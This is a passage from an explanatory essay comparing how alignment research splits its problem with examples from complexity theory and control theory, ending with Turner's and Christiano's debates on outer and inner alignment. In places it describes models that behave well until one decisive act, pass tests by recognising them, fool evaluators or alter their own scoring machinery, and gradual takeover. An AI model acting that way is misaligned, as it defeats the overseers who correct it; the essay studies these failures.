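If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the task, D is 2³⁰, or about a billion. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the other term is only 10,000, so D dominates. But Scott Aaronson had shown that, however large D is, two parties with the same prior need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, which is 1,000 here. With M tasks and N agents, Nayebi's bound becomes MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Nayebi finds additional exponential slowdowns when the agents have limited computing power and noisy messages.

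Nayebi describes the setting as a best case, meaning that anything inefficient there will be worse in practice. Because an upper bound shows only how many messages are enough, not how many are necessary, he also gives a lower bound. He summarises it as showing that no protocol can avoid the overhead of exponentially many tasks or agents.

Even a lower bound applies to alignment only if every aligned AI has to solve the agreement problem, which is doubtful. A shop assistant can try to do what the shopkeeper wants without matching her estimate of every possible outcome, for example by asking her about the few cases that come up. Agreement isn't sufficient for alignment either. The assistant who is waiting for the keys could agree with her perfectly about what would be good for the shop and still rob it. Nayebi's result is best read as a warning against plans that require an AI to learn people's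 values across an enormous range of cases.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

A field can have an exact network of reductions and still be wrong about which problems are hard. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches for a pair that brings the sum to zero by moving inward from both ends, which takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map of n towns. The textbook method checks, for each pair, whether a route through each of the other towns is shorter, which takes about n³ steps.

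Decades of work improved these methods only slightly. Researchers came to assume that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps or shortest paths in n^(3−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. They then used reductions to explain why no one had found faster algorithms for many other problems.

One such reduction uses a version of 3SUM with three lists, where the problem is to decide whether a number a from the first list plus a number b from the second equals a number c from the third. The reduction places marks on three horizontal lines at heights 0, 1 and 2, with each a at position 2a on the bottom line, each c at position c on the middle line, and each b at position 2b on the top line. Three marks, one from each horizontal line, lie on a straight line exactly when a + b = c. For example, if a = 2, b = 5 and c = 7, the marks from bottom to top are at 4, 7 and 10, with a shift of three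 units to the right each time. A fast way to find such straight lines would therefore solve 3SUM quickly. A reduction in the other direction also exists, so the two problems are equivalent.

Other reductions go only one way. If we plot each number x in a 3SUM list at the point (x, x³), three different points lie on a straight line exactly when their x values add up to zero. 3SUM is therefore a special case of finding three points on a line among points anywhere in the plane, so researchers took 3SUM's apparent hardness as evidence that the general problem was hard.

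All this had a weaker foundation than NP-completeness. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why people believed the 3SUM hypothesis. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM, but there was no equivalent of the Cook-Levin theorem, which shows that if satisfiability were easy, a whole class of problems would be too.

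Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). Their algorithms solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the underlying algorithm after an employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

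Suppose N shoppers each have a list, N shops each have some stock, and there are D kinds of goods, where D is much smaller than N. The algorithm determines, for certain pairs of shopper and shop, whether the shop stocks anything on the shopper's list. Checking the pairs one at a time takes about D steps per pair. Fast matrix multiplication can check every possible pair in about N² steps, but this wastes work on pairs that aren't needed.

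The new method starts from a matrix multiplication algorithm that splits the work into many branches, and follows only the branches needed for the requested pairs. Many pairs share intermediate calculations. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a simplified version whose basic rule computes each answer by adding six shared products and subtracting one used only for that answer. For up to N²/√D pairs, with D at most N^(1/18), the method of Alman and Vassilevska Williams takes about N²/D^0.063 steps.

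Researchers had already reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to a more general form of the shop problem to show that the general form was hard. With small changes, most of these reductions produce cases in which D is small. This special case therefore contained the difficulty of both problems, and solving it solved them too. The balanced form, where D is not small, still has no faster algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest its hardness as one possible replacement for the disproved hypotheses.

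The speed-up is useless in practice so far. Even ignoring the method's enormous fixed overhead, a 3SUM list would need about 10^376 numbers before n^1.9992 fell to half of n². *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) soon lowered the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945, which reduces that list length to about 10^55. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement of this kind, however small, so they are false.

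The effect on other problems depended on the direction of the reductions:

| Problem | Connection | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Second-shortest route between two towns | Equivalent to shortest paths | Faster algorithm |
| Three numbers in arithmetic progression | Equivalent to 3SUM | Faster algorithm |
| Lightest set of k linked points in a weighted network | Reduces to a problem the new method solves | Faster algorithm |
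| Three points on a line in the plane | 3SUM reduces to it | No faster algorithm, but the evidence that it is hard is gone |
| Four numbers that add up to zero | 3SUM reduces to it | No faster algorithm |

The equivalences all survived, because a proof that two problems are equally hard remains valid when both turn out to be easier than expected. The problem of three points on a line also illustrates the asymmetry. For years, the special case on the curve had supported the belief that the general problem was hard. Researchers then found a faster algorithm for the special case, but it did not give them one for the general problem.

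Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another central assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that satisfiability with three entries per condition takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n letters and some fixed c above zero. Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that statements derived from the hypothesis could still be true. For instance, the *orthogonal vectors* problem is to decide whether a collection of lists of zeros and ones contains two with no 1 in the same position. The conjecture that this problem is hard followed from a stronger form of the hypothesis, which has also been refuted. But the conjecture remains open because, as Chukhin explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), the reduction goes only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors.

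Researchers could even reuse many of the old reductions. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replaced the failed hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. For the problem of finding a round trip through every town on a map whose roads never cross, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The weaker one rules out exponents of n^(1/2−ε), which is nearly as strong.

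Nobody has a reduction of this kind for alignment, because a reduction requires both problems to be stated exactly, and alignment hasn't been. Researchers therefore cannot prove that a subproblem contains the hard part, or that solving it would solve the rest. Their beliefs about which part is hard also rest on weaker evidence than the 3SUM hypothesis did, because complexity theorists could state exactly what they had tried and failed to do.

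### Three informal checks

Without a reduction, people have to judge each subproblem on its details. The three questions below are proposed here as a rough aid. They can help, but passing them doesn't prove that a subproblem contains the hard part.

*Does each known failure have a counterpart in the special case?* Known failures of alignment include a training score that rewards flattery, a model that keeps its skills in new situations but not the intended goal, and a model that behaves well until it has enough power for one decisive act. Flattery has a counterpart in the low-stakes setting, because people can still reward the wrong answers, but the model waiting for a decisive act does not. In Nayebi's setting both parties sincerely want to agree, so a model with a hidden goal has no counterpart there either. A solution to the special case would not address the failures that have no counterpart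 in it. This check can't detect failures that nobody has thought of, and people who disagree about what the hard part is will weigh the failures differently.

*Could a plainly unsafe system satisfy the formal statement?* The best way to answer is to try to describe one, such as the model that recognises when it is being tested and so passes every sampled requirement in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework. Similarly, an AI that turned the Earth into diamond would fully satisfy the statement of Soares's problem. Soares knows this and still thinks the problem is worth solving, so a "yes" doesn't make a subproblem worthless. It does mean that satisfying the formal statement isn't enough to call a system safe.

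*Is there a stated route for removing the added assumption?* For satisfiability with three entries per condition, the route is the rule for splitting longer conditions. For a ball thrown without air, a physicist can add drag to the equations and calculate how much the answer changes. A promise that future work will relax the assumption is much weaker. A good route for the low-stakes setting would at least include an account of how the guarantee weakens as single decisions matter more. If the guarantee disappears as soon as one decision can do serious harm, it probably depended mostly on the low-stakes assumption.

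## Control theory: solving estimation and control separately

Dividing a problem into parts, as researchers do with outer and inner alignment, loses nothing if the best solutions to the parts combine into the best solution to the whole. Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes automatically, has a theorem that one such division loses nothing. The theorem is correct, but engineers who relied on it could still produce dangerously fragile designs.

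A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and uses the measurements to decide what to do next. For example, an autopilot that keeps a boat in the middle of a channel receives a position reading once a minute and moves the boat sideways. Currents push the boat at random, and the readings contain errors. The autopilot therefore has to do both estimation (working out where the boat is) and control (choosing how far to move it).

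Suppose the currents shift the boat by a random amount with variance 1 each minute, and the errors in the readings have variance 2. If x is the boat's distance from the centre and u is the correction, the designer wants to minimize the long-run average of x² + 6u², where 6u² stands for fuel.

If the autopilot had the exact position, the best rule would be to correct a third of the distance each minute. If it only had to track the boat, the best rule would be to predict the position and then move the prediction halfway towards the new reading. The best autopilot for the whole task combines these rules and corrects a third of the *estimated* distance. The designer has to change only the control rule if fuel becomes more expensive, and only the estimation rule if the sensor gets worse.

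This works because steering doesn't affect how accurate the estimate is. The autopilot has a record of every correction and can allow for its effect, so after each reading the error in the estimate has variance 1 however the boat was steered. The expected value of x² is then the square of the estimate plus 1. The designer can't change the 1, and can therefore solve the problem as if the position were known, using the estimate in place of x.

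### The separation principle

The general version is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem, or LQG. The state x is now a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the controller receives only the measurements y:

ẋ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v.

The matrices A, B and C describe the system, and w and v are random noise. "Linear" means x and u enter these equations only through multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. "Quadratic" refers to the cost, the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer chooses the weights Q and R. "Gaussian" means the noise follows a bell curve.

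According to the separation principle, the designer can find the best estimator (the Kalman filter) without considering Q and R, and the best controller for a fully known state (the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR) without considering the noise. Each comes from its own Riccati equation, a kind of quadratic equation for matrices. Combining the two gives the lowest cost of any controller, including nonlinear ones.

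According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010), the procedure appeals to engineers because it is fast and automatic, and because the resulting controller is certain to stabilise the system, provided the model is right.

### Doyle's counterexample

No model is exactly right, so engineers also want to know a design's *margins*, meaning how wrong the model can be before the system becomes unstable and small deviations grow instead of dying out. For example, an actuator (such as the boat's thruster) may be m times as strong as the designer believes. The range of m that the design tolerates is its gain margin. There may also be a delay that the model omits, which engineers measure as a phase shift. A 60-degree shift delays an oscillation by a sixth of a cycle.

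When the controller has the full state, the margins are large. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that a system with a single actuator stays stable for any m from one half upward, or for a phase shift of up to 60 degrees. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace this robustness to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved.

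Let L be the complex number that describes how one trip round the feedback loop changes the size and timing of an oscillation. The system reaches the edge of instability when mL = −1 at some frequency. Kalman's inequality is |1 + L| ≥ 1, so L never falls inside the circle of radius 1 around −1. That circle contains −1/m for every m above one half, so mL cannot equal −1 for any such m. The 60 degrees come from the case where L has size 1. L is then at least 1 away from −1, so the angle between them is at least 60 degrees, the angle in an equilateral triangle.

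Proponents of LQG took these guarantees as a sign that optimal controllers were naturally robust. But the guarantees assume that the controller has the full state, and in practice it usually has to rely on an estimator. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed once the estimator is in the loop.

John Doyle's example has two states and one sensor:

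ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,  ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w,  y = x₁ + v.

Without control, this system is unstable. The same disturbance w, with intensity σ, acts on both states, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The optimal controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The designer solves the two parts separately. When the states are known, the best controller is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The best estimator compares the sensor reading with its prediction and corrects both state estimates at a rate of d times the discrepancy, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The designer then feeds the estimates into the controller.

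Now suppose the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The real system receives mu, but the estimator still calculates as if it received u. The combined system has four variables (two states and two estimates), and whether it is stable depends on a polynomial of degree four. All the coefficients must be positive, and the last two are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df  and  1 + (1 − m)df.

The second is positive only if m is less than 1 + 1/(df).

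With q = σ = 5, both f and d equal 5, so the limit is 1.04. An actuator just over 4 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. The complete stability calculation also gives a lower limit on m of about 0.915. If the controller could measure both states, the same f would keep the system stable for every m above 0.4.

The designer cannot fix this by adjusting q and σ. If both are a million, the upper limit is an error of one part in a million. As both shrink towards zero, f and d approach 4, and the limit never exceeds 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

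An ordinary PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, can use the same sensor to keep the system stable for every m above about one third, so the problem isn't inherent in the system. The PID controller performs worse by the LQG criterion when the model is exactly right, but an engineer would probably prefer it.

The separation argument relied on steering having no effect on the estimate's error. When m differs from 1, steering does affect the error, because the estimator accounts for the wrong amount of steering. Doyle's estimator is also badly suited to correcting this mistake, because it is tuned for a disturbance that pushes both states equally, while an actuator error enters only through x₂.

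This is consistent with the theorem, since no controller has a lower cost than Doyle's when m is exactly 1. But the cost is averaged over the noise with the model held fixed, so it does not penalise a design for failing at m = 1.05. Because the cost function left out robustness, even optimising each part perfectly could not ensure it.

Some LQG designs are robust anyway. The autopilot from the boat example would keep the boat stable even if the thruster were almost sixteen times as strong as the model assumed. But engineers have to check each design. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a cart balances a pole using only measurements of the cart's position. The LQG design becomes unstable if the gain falls by about 0.8 percent, and choosing different weights changes this figure little. This is partly due to the task, since no controller that measures only the cart's position could have large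 stability margins.

### Putting robustness into the objective

Doyle's note suggested a repair, designing the estimator for fictitious noise, which he and Gunter Stein developed into *loop transfer recovery*. The designer pretends that large random disturbances enter at the actuator, so the estimator corrects quickly for errors there. In Doyle's example with q = σ = 1, the system is stable for m between 0.92 and 1.06. With extremely strong fictitious noise at the actuator, the range becomes roughly 0.47 to 167.

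The estimator is then no longer the best one for the real noise. The method also can't fully recover the margins for systems that first respond in the wrong direction, such as an aircraft that dips as it begins to climb. But priorities had changed, and Doyle and Stein (1981), in *Multivariable feedback design*, treated uncertainty about the system as the basic issue in feedback design.

*H-infinity control*, which George Zames introduced around the same time, makes robustness part of the objective. The designer minimises the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. This covers modelling errors because an actuator that is 20 percent too strong acts like a correct actuator plus a disturbance equal to 20 percent of the control signal. MIT derives the condition for stability. If the loop amplifies such disturbances by a factor of less than 5 on their way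 back to the control signal, an error of up to 20 percent cannot sustain itself, because 0.2 times any factor below 5 is less than 1.

Engineers had good reasons to model noise as random, but H-infinity control assumes it always occurs at the worst frequency. In *Robust and optimal control*, his own history of the field, Doyle (1996) acknowledges that this would have seemed misguided if it hadn't allowed designers to handle noise and modelling errors together.

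The new objective also made separation less simple. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989) proved that some controller can keep the amplification below a target γ if and only if three conditions hold. A Riccati equation for control must have a suitable solution X, a Riccati equation for estimation must have a suitable solution Y, and the largest eigenvalue of XY must be less than γ².

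The third condition matters even in a simple case, such as a boat that the autopilot steers continuously, with every weight and noise level set to 1. Both Riccati equations then have the solution γ/√(γ² − 1), which exists for any γ above 1. But that condition, XY < γ², holds only when γ is above √2, or about 1.41. A designer who aimed for a γ of 1.2 could solve the control and estimation parts separately, but no controller would meet that target for the whole system.

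In H-infinity control, the estimator also depends on the control problem. In LQG, one state estimate works for every possible cost function. The H-infinity estimator instead estimates the action the full-information controller would take, assuming that the worst disturbance for that controller is present, so changing the cost means changing the estimator. As γ grows very large, the terms for the worst disturbance shrink toward zero and the design approaches the LQG one. Doyle and colleagues therefore recovered a separation structure, but the designer has to check that the parts are compatible and pass information from one to the other.

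### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The separation principle also assumes a single controller that remembers everything it has measured and done. Some researchers conjectured that linear controllers would remain optimal without this assumption. Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) refuted the conjecture with a problem of only two steps.

A random number x₀ has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller measures x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁ to produce x₁, with a penalty of k²u₁². The second controller receives x₁ plus noise of variance 1 and chooses u₂, with a penalty of (x₁ − u₂)². The dynamics are linear, the penalties are quadratic, and x₀ and the noise are Gaussian, but the second controller doesn't have the first one's measurement.

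Let k be 0.1 and σ be 10. The best linear design has an expected cost of 0.99, barely better than leaving x₀ alone and having the second controller copy its noisy reading. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves every positive number to 10 and every negative number to −10. For instance, it moves 7 to 10, which costs 0.01 × 3², or 0.09. The second controller can then tell 10 from −10 almost without error, since the noise is rarely larger than 2 or 3. The expected cost of this design is about 0.40.

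The first controller's correction now also affects what information the second receives, so the designer can no longer solve estimation and control separately. In LQG, a single controller with perfect memory already has all its past observations, so the designer can ignore the use of actions to pass information.

Later researchers used more than two landing points and showed that the best linear design can be arbitrarily many times worse than a nonlinear one. But if designers judge the same system by its worst-case amplification, as in H-infinity control, linear controllers are optimal. Whether the simple design is good enough therefore depends on both the objective and who has which information.

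Witsenhausen expected the problem to matter most for large systems with widely separated stations, such as air traffic control and space missions. Communication between stations can be slow, noisy or expensive, so they can't all act on the same data.

### Adaptive control and unmodelled dynamics

Doyle's controllers have fixed settings. An *adaptive* controller adjusts its settings while it runs, so it can handle a system whose parameters the designer doesn't know. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive methods were stable for any starting error. This was a major achievement because a controller whose settings keep changing makes the whole system nonlinear and much harder to analyse.

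The proofs assumed that the designer knows the system's *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that this assumption never holds for a physical system. They listed two "facts of life" that the theory left out: every real system has fast dynamics that the model omits, such as small delays, and no one can isolate it from unknown disturbances, such as the hum of mains electricity.

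*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) simulates a system with a slow response that the designer has modelled and a response about fifteen times faster that the designer has not. The controller receives a constant command while a small sine wave disturbs the measured output. For a long time the output appears to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's settings keeps drifting until the system suddenly becomes unstable.

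The drift comes from the adjustment rule, which changes each setting in proportion to a measured signal multiplied by the current error. In the idealised theory, the error dies away and the adjustments stop. But a lasting disturbance appears in both the signal and the error, and the product of two matching sine waves does not average to zero, so the setting keeps moving in one direction. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found this drift with sine waves at every frequency they tried, and even with a constant disturbance.

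Their 1982 paper concluded that engineers could not use any of these algorithms with confidence. The more moderate 1985 version allowed for using the algorithms with a "safety net", such as a backup controller known to be stable, and called for research into how adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones.

Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, gave a different diagnosis in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one setting, and the controller in the simulation was adjusting two. The two settings could therefore drift along a curve of combinations that fit the data equally well. Åström proposed either using commands that vary slowly enough and strongly enough to determine both settings, or switching off adaptation when the data are uninformative. He thought several practical systems already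 followed versions of the second rule.

These explanations are compatible, and both suggest that the proofs were fragile. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) similarly noted that small neglected time constants can destroy the condition on which the earlier theory depended. By then researchers had started on repairs. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) identified five ways adaptive systems become unstable and gave conditions under which a modified controller avoids them.

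An engineer could have used Doyle's system safely if the actuator happened to match the model. The problem with the adaptive proofs was more serious, because no physical system meets their assumptions exactly. Such a proof is useful in practice only if its conclusion roughly holds when its assumptions roughly hold, but a small violation of these assumptions could eventually lead to complete failure.

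### What the idealised theory contributed

The best defence of LQG is that its techniques later helped researchers fix its lack of robustness. In the early 1980s, H-infinity researchers mostly used methods from other branches of mathematics, and many thought the techniques behind LQG were becoming obsolete. The first general solution, in 1984, required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers. Doyle credits the much simpler 1989 solution to a return to familiar optimal control techniques. By 1996, researchers could also analyse random noise and an uncertain model together, which he thought had essentially completed the cycle of research that began with LQG's lack of robustness.

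This defence is persuasive, but the theory answered a question that came from older engineering practice. Engineers had used gain and phase margins for decades before LQG, and critics said the new theory neglected them. Supporters replied by citing the LQR guarantees, which Doyle later described as having no practical value. Without the older concept of a margin, engineers might have discovered the omission only when their controllers failed.

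The defence also works less well for Witsenhausen's problem, even though the problem looks like a small change to LQG. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal design exists but could not find it. His computer experiments suggested that there are many, possibly infinitely many, designs that no small adjustment improves, so a search can easily stop at a poor one. The Riccati equations that helped repair LQG do not solve this problem, because they produce linear controllers.

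## Splitting alignment into a good objective and faithful learning of it

Many alignment researchers have divided their problem into outer and inner alignment, much as control engineers divide theirs into estimation and control. Control engineers have a theorem that specifies when they can solve the two parts separately, but alignment researchers do not.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced this division in 2019. They were concerned with trained models that are themselves *optimisers*, meaning they search possible plans for ones that score well by some internal standard. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between what the developers intend and the training objective, and *inner alignment* means closing the gap between that objective and the model's internal standard. Something can serve a purpose without being an optimiser (a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do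 it), so developers might avoid the inner problem by preventing optimisers from arising in training.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes language models that raised their scores by writing longer answers. This is an example of outer failure because the developers wanted better answers, but the objective also favoured longer ones, so a model that pursued it faithfully would pad its answers.

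*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells an example of inner failure from a video game. The designers wanted an agent to collect a coin, and they rewarded it for exactly that. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead.

Even these examples don't fit the two categories as neatly as the definitions suggest. The designers could have prevented the second failure by moving the coin around in training, which would have changed neither the reward rule nor the learning algorithm.

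### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the division makes alignment harder than it needs to be, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022). He criticized a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about scoring well on it.

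He imagines developers who want diamonds and score each plan by how many diamonds a very smart person expects it to produce. A model perfectly faithful to this objective cares about the person's estimate, not about diamonds. If a plan would fool the person into expecting more diamonds, the model prefers it. The objective therefore has to be right about every plan the model could think of, including plans that exploit the objective's own mistakes.

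Turner is 95 percent confident that any such objective has exploitable mistakes. A superintelligent model would be searching exponentially many possible plans, and judging real-world plans is imprecise. He points out that nobody has written an objective this robust even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and then stopping. Some physical machine also has to calculate the score, so a model that can act on the world could always raise its score by altering the machine.

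Alignment doesn't seem to require anything so robust. Someone who wants a fun evening picks the plan she thinks will be fun. She isn't trying to find the plan that her own judgement would rate highest, so she has no reason to look for flaws in that judgement. If a model cared about diamonds this way, it would have no reason to fool anyone about them.

Turner's next premise is that the training objective doesn't have to describe the goal. A training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, much as a sculptor uses a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the behavior she ultimately wants. Developers could delete the scoring program between adjustments and restore it before the next one, and the trained network would be the same.

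The last premise is that training may not make a model care about its objective anyway. Turner's evidence comes from people. The brain has circuits that reward things like eating sugar, and these shape what a person comes to want, but most people do not spend their lives trying to activate the circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to do that. Turner contrasts him with a patient who had an electrode in her brain for pain relief, found it pleasurable, and spent whole days pressing the button while ignoring her family. By the 2019 definitions, ordinary human values are failures of inner alignment, so the plan would be trying to rule out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds in his favour.

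He concludes that the real difficulty is to predict which training signals produce which motives.

In reply to a draft, Christiano wrote that the objective doesn't have to be exact. It has to track what people want closely enough, in the situations the AI can reach, that the AI can't predict where the two differ. This is a weaker requirement than safety under unlimited optimisation, but it is still hard to meet if the AI is much smarter than the people who wrote the objective.

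Evan Hubinger had already conceded part of the point. He thought "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to presume that developers should first find an aligned objective and then find a model that optimises it. Turner wrote a dialogue setting out Hubinger's newer view, and Hubinger accepted it as reasonable. On this view, developers who reward an AI for reaching gold coins are aiming for a model that cares about gold coins, and it doesn't matter in principle that a fake video of coins could fool whoever gives the rewards. In practice, Hubinger expects they will need more varied rewards to rule out a model that also cares about silver coins or one that learns to deceive them.

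Rohin Shah compares the two ways of describing training to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. He treats the claim that training makes a model seek high scores as a useful approximation, and says that thinking through each adjustment to the model is more accurate but much harder. Turner accepts the approximation for chess, where a program can check who has won and developers can reward winning.

One reader agreed with Turner that objectives shape models without installing goals in them, but thought this made alignment harder, because developers have even less control over the result. This is a fair reply, because Turner removes one reason for pessimism, that nobody can write a perfect objective, but doesn't supply a method for alignment. He says nobody knows what would result from even a simple scheme, such as rewarding an AI whenever it makes someone smile.

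### The low-stakes setting

Christiano raised a different complaint in 2021. He was working on roughly the outer half of the problem and wasn't sure that "find a good objective" was a meaningful goal. Must the objective be good in every conceivable situation, or only in those that come up in training? If only in training, what determines how the model behaves elsewhere?

A researcher who leaves such questions open can assume away the difficulty without noticing. Christiano gave two examples from his own work. If he had assumed that models generalise correctly whenever the objective is good, he might have overlooked how they generalise from questions whose answers people can check to those whose answers people can't. If he had assumed that models try to score well, he might have relied on rewarding them for very long-term predictions, which he considered basically a dead end.

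He therefore replaced outer alignment with a special case of alignment, in which decisions are *low-stakes*. This means that people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Among other things, no AI can then quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources.

Distribution shift then becomes tolerable. Suppose the shopkeeper moves her assistant to Saturdays and he serves the tourists badly. She corrects him, and after a few weeks he improves. If no single sale matters much, she has lost little. She can correct him without having foreseen what Saturdays would be like, but she still needs a good objective to give the right corrections.

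The low-stakes assumption is also about the world the AI works in, whereas "assume that the AI tries to optimise the objective" is about the AI itself, which researchers are supposed to be designing. Christiano agreed with a reader that this makes the low-stakes assumption harder to abuse. Researchers can't use it to excuse a training method that itself creates high stakes.

Here is the formal version. The AI receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T], one for each decision.

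- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step.
- ρ is an upper bound on U[t](y) − U[t](y′) for any two outputs, so it is the most that one decision can matter.
- k is the *latency*. Developers can train the AI on all the data up to step t before it makes decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor".

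Suppose that no decision can lose more than 1 unit, that retraining takes k = 1,000 decisions, and that the AI makes T = 100 million decisions. Ignoring constants, the permitted gap is 1 × k × √T = 1 × 1,000 × 10,000, which is 10 million units, or 0.1 per decision. After 10 billion decisions the gap is 100 million units, but only 0.01 per decision. The guarantee rules nothing out until T exceeds a million, because up to that point k√T is at least T, and the AI can't lose more than T units in T decisions anyway.

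Now suppose that one of the 100 million decisions can lead to a loss of a billion units. Then ρ is a billion and the permitted gap is 10¹⁶. The largest possible total loss is a billion on that decision plus 1 on each of the others, or about 1.1 billion. The permitted gap is about nine million times larger than this, so the guarantee is meaningless.

### The regret argument

Christiano argued that in this setting a good objective is enough. An AI's *regret* is how much less utility it produces than an aligned model would, and he wanted to show that ordinary training keeps regret within the bound. For simplicity, he set k to 1 and began by assuming that developers can calculate U[t] exactly.

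The argument first divides the total regret among the individual decisions. Let y\*[t] be the aligned output at step t. The loss from decision t is U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). But U[t] assumes that everything after step t is aligned, so producing y[t] and then behaving well is the same as arriving at step t + 1 and producing the aligned output there:

U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]).

When we add up the losses, the middle terms cancel, leaving U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]), the utility of an AI that was aligned throughout minus the utility of the actual one.

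For example, suppose an AI makes three decisions, and an aligned AI would earn 10 by making all three. If the actual AI makes the first decision and an aligned AI makes the other two, they earn 9. If the actual AI makes the first two, they still earn 9, and if it makes all three, it earns 7. The losses from the three decisions are 1, 0 and 2, which add up to 3, the difference between 10 and 7. This step is exact and holds for any AI. It also covers a decision that makes later situations worse, because U[t] includes all later consequences.

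Next, the developers train the AI by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the estimated loss. Here there is a theorem, provided that the loss is a *convex*, or bowl-shaped, function of the parameters and that the comparison is with one fixed model. Let w be the current parameters, w\* those of the aligned model, g the slope of the loss at w, and η the size of the step. After one step, the squared distance to the aligned model is

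|w − ηg − w\*|² = |w − w\*|² − 2η g·(w − w\*) + η²|g|².

In a bowl, the loss at w exceeds the loss at w\* by at most g·(w − w\*). So whenever the current model does much worse than the aligned one, a small step must bring it closer. It can only come closer so many times, which limits the total regret. Adding up all T steps gives a regret of at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the starting distance and G is the steepest slope. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes this DG√T. The stakes enter through G, because losses are steeper when decisions matter more. Christiano thought that longer delays would not change the argument much.

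The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. It has many valleys, and the slope at one point may lead away from the aligned model. For networks, Christiano gave a heuristic argument that failing to find the best parameters should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, and he said he would revise his view if others didn't. A reader objected that the comparison should be with whatever people would use in place of the AI, such as human workers.

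Christiano also needs the aligned model to be not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He says that any satisfactory alignment method has to explain this anyway. That is true, but it means that his premise about training assumes a solution to a substantial part of the inner problem. If gradient descent finds an approval-seeking model much more easily than one that wants to help, the heuristic gives little reassurance.

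Finally, nobody can calculate U[t], because whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge years later. Christiano therefore lowered the target to doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what can be known at the time. Even this is still demanding for the objective because, as another reader noted, the training signal now has to generalise far instead of the model. If tourists never complain, the shopkeeper's assistant will learn nothing about serving them, even if she updates him every evening.

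### What the assumption removes

The low-stakes setting leaves out sudden, irreversible harm, and with it any model that waits for one decisive chance.

Christiano replied that the setting could still be very dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, so no AI could take over suddenly. But if people can't understand what the pieces are for, things can still go wrong gradually, just as a bookkeeper whose employer can't read accounts can steal a little every day. Retraining doesn't prevent this, because each day's work looks fine to the person correcting it.

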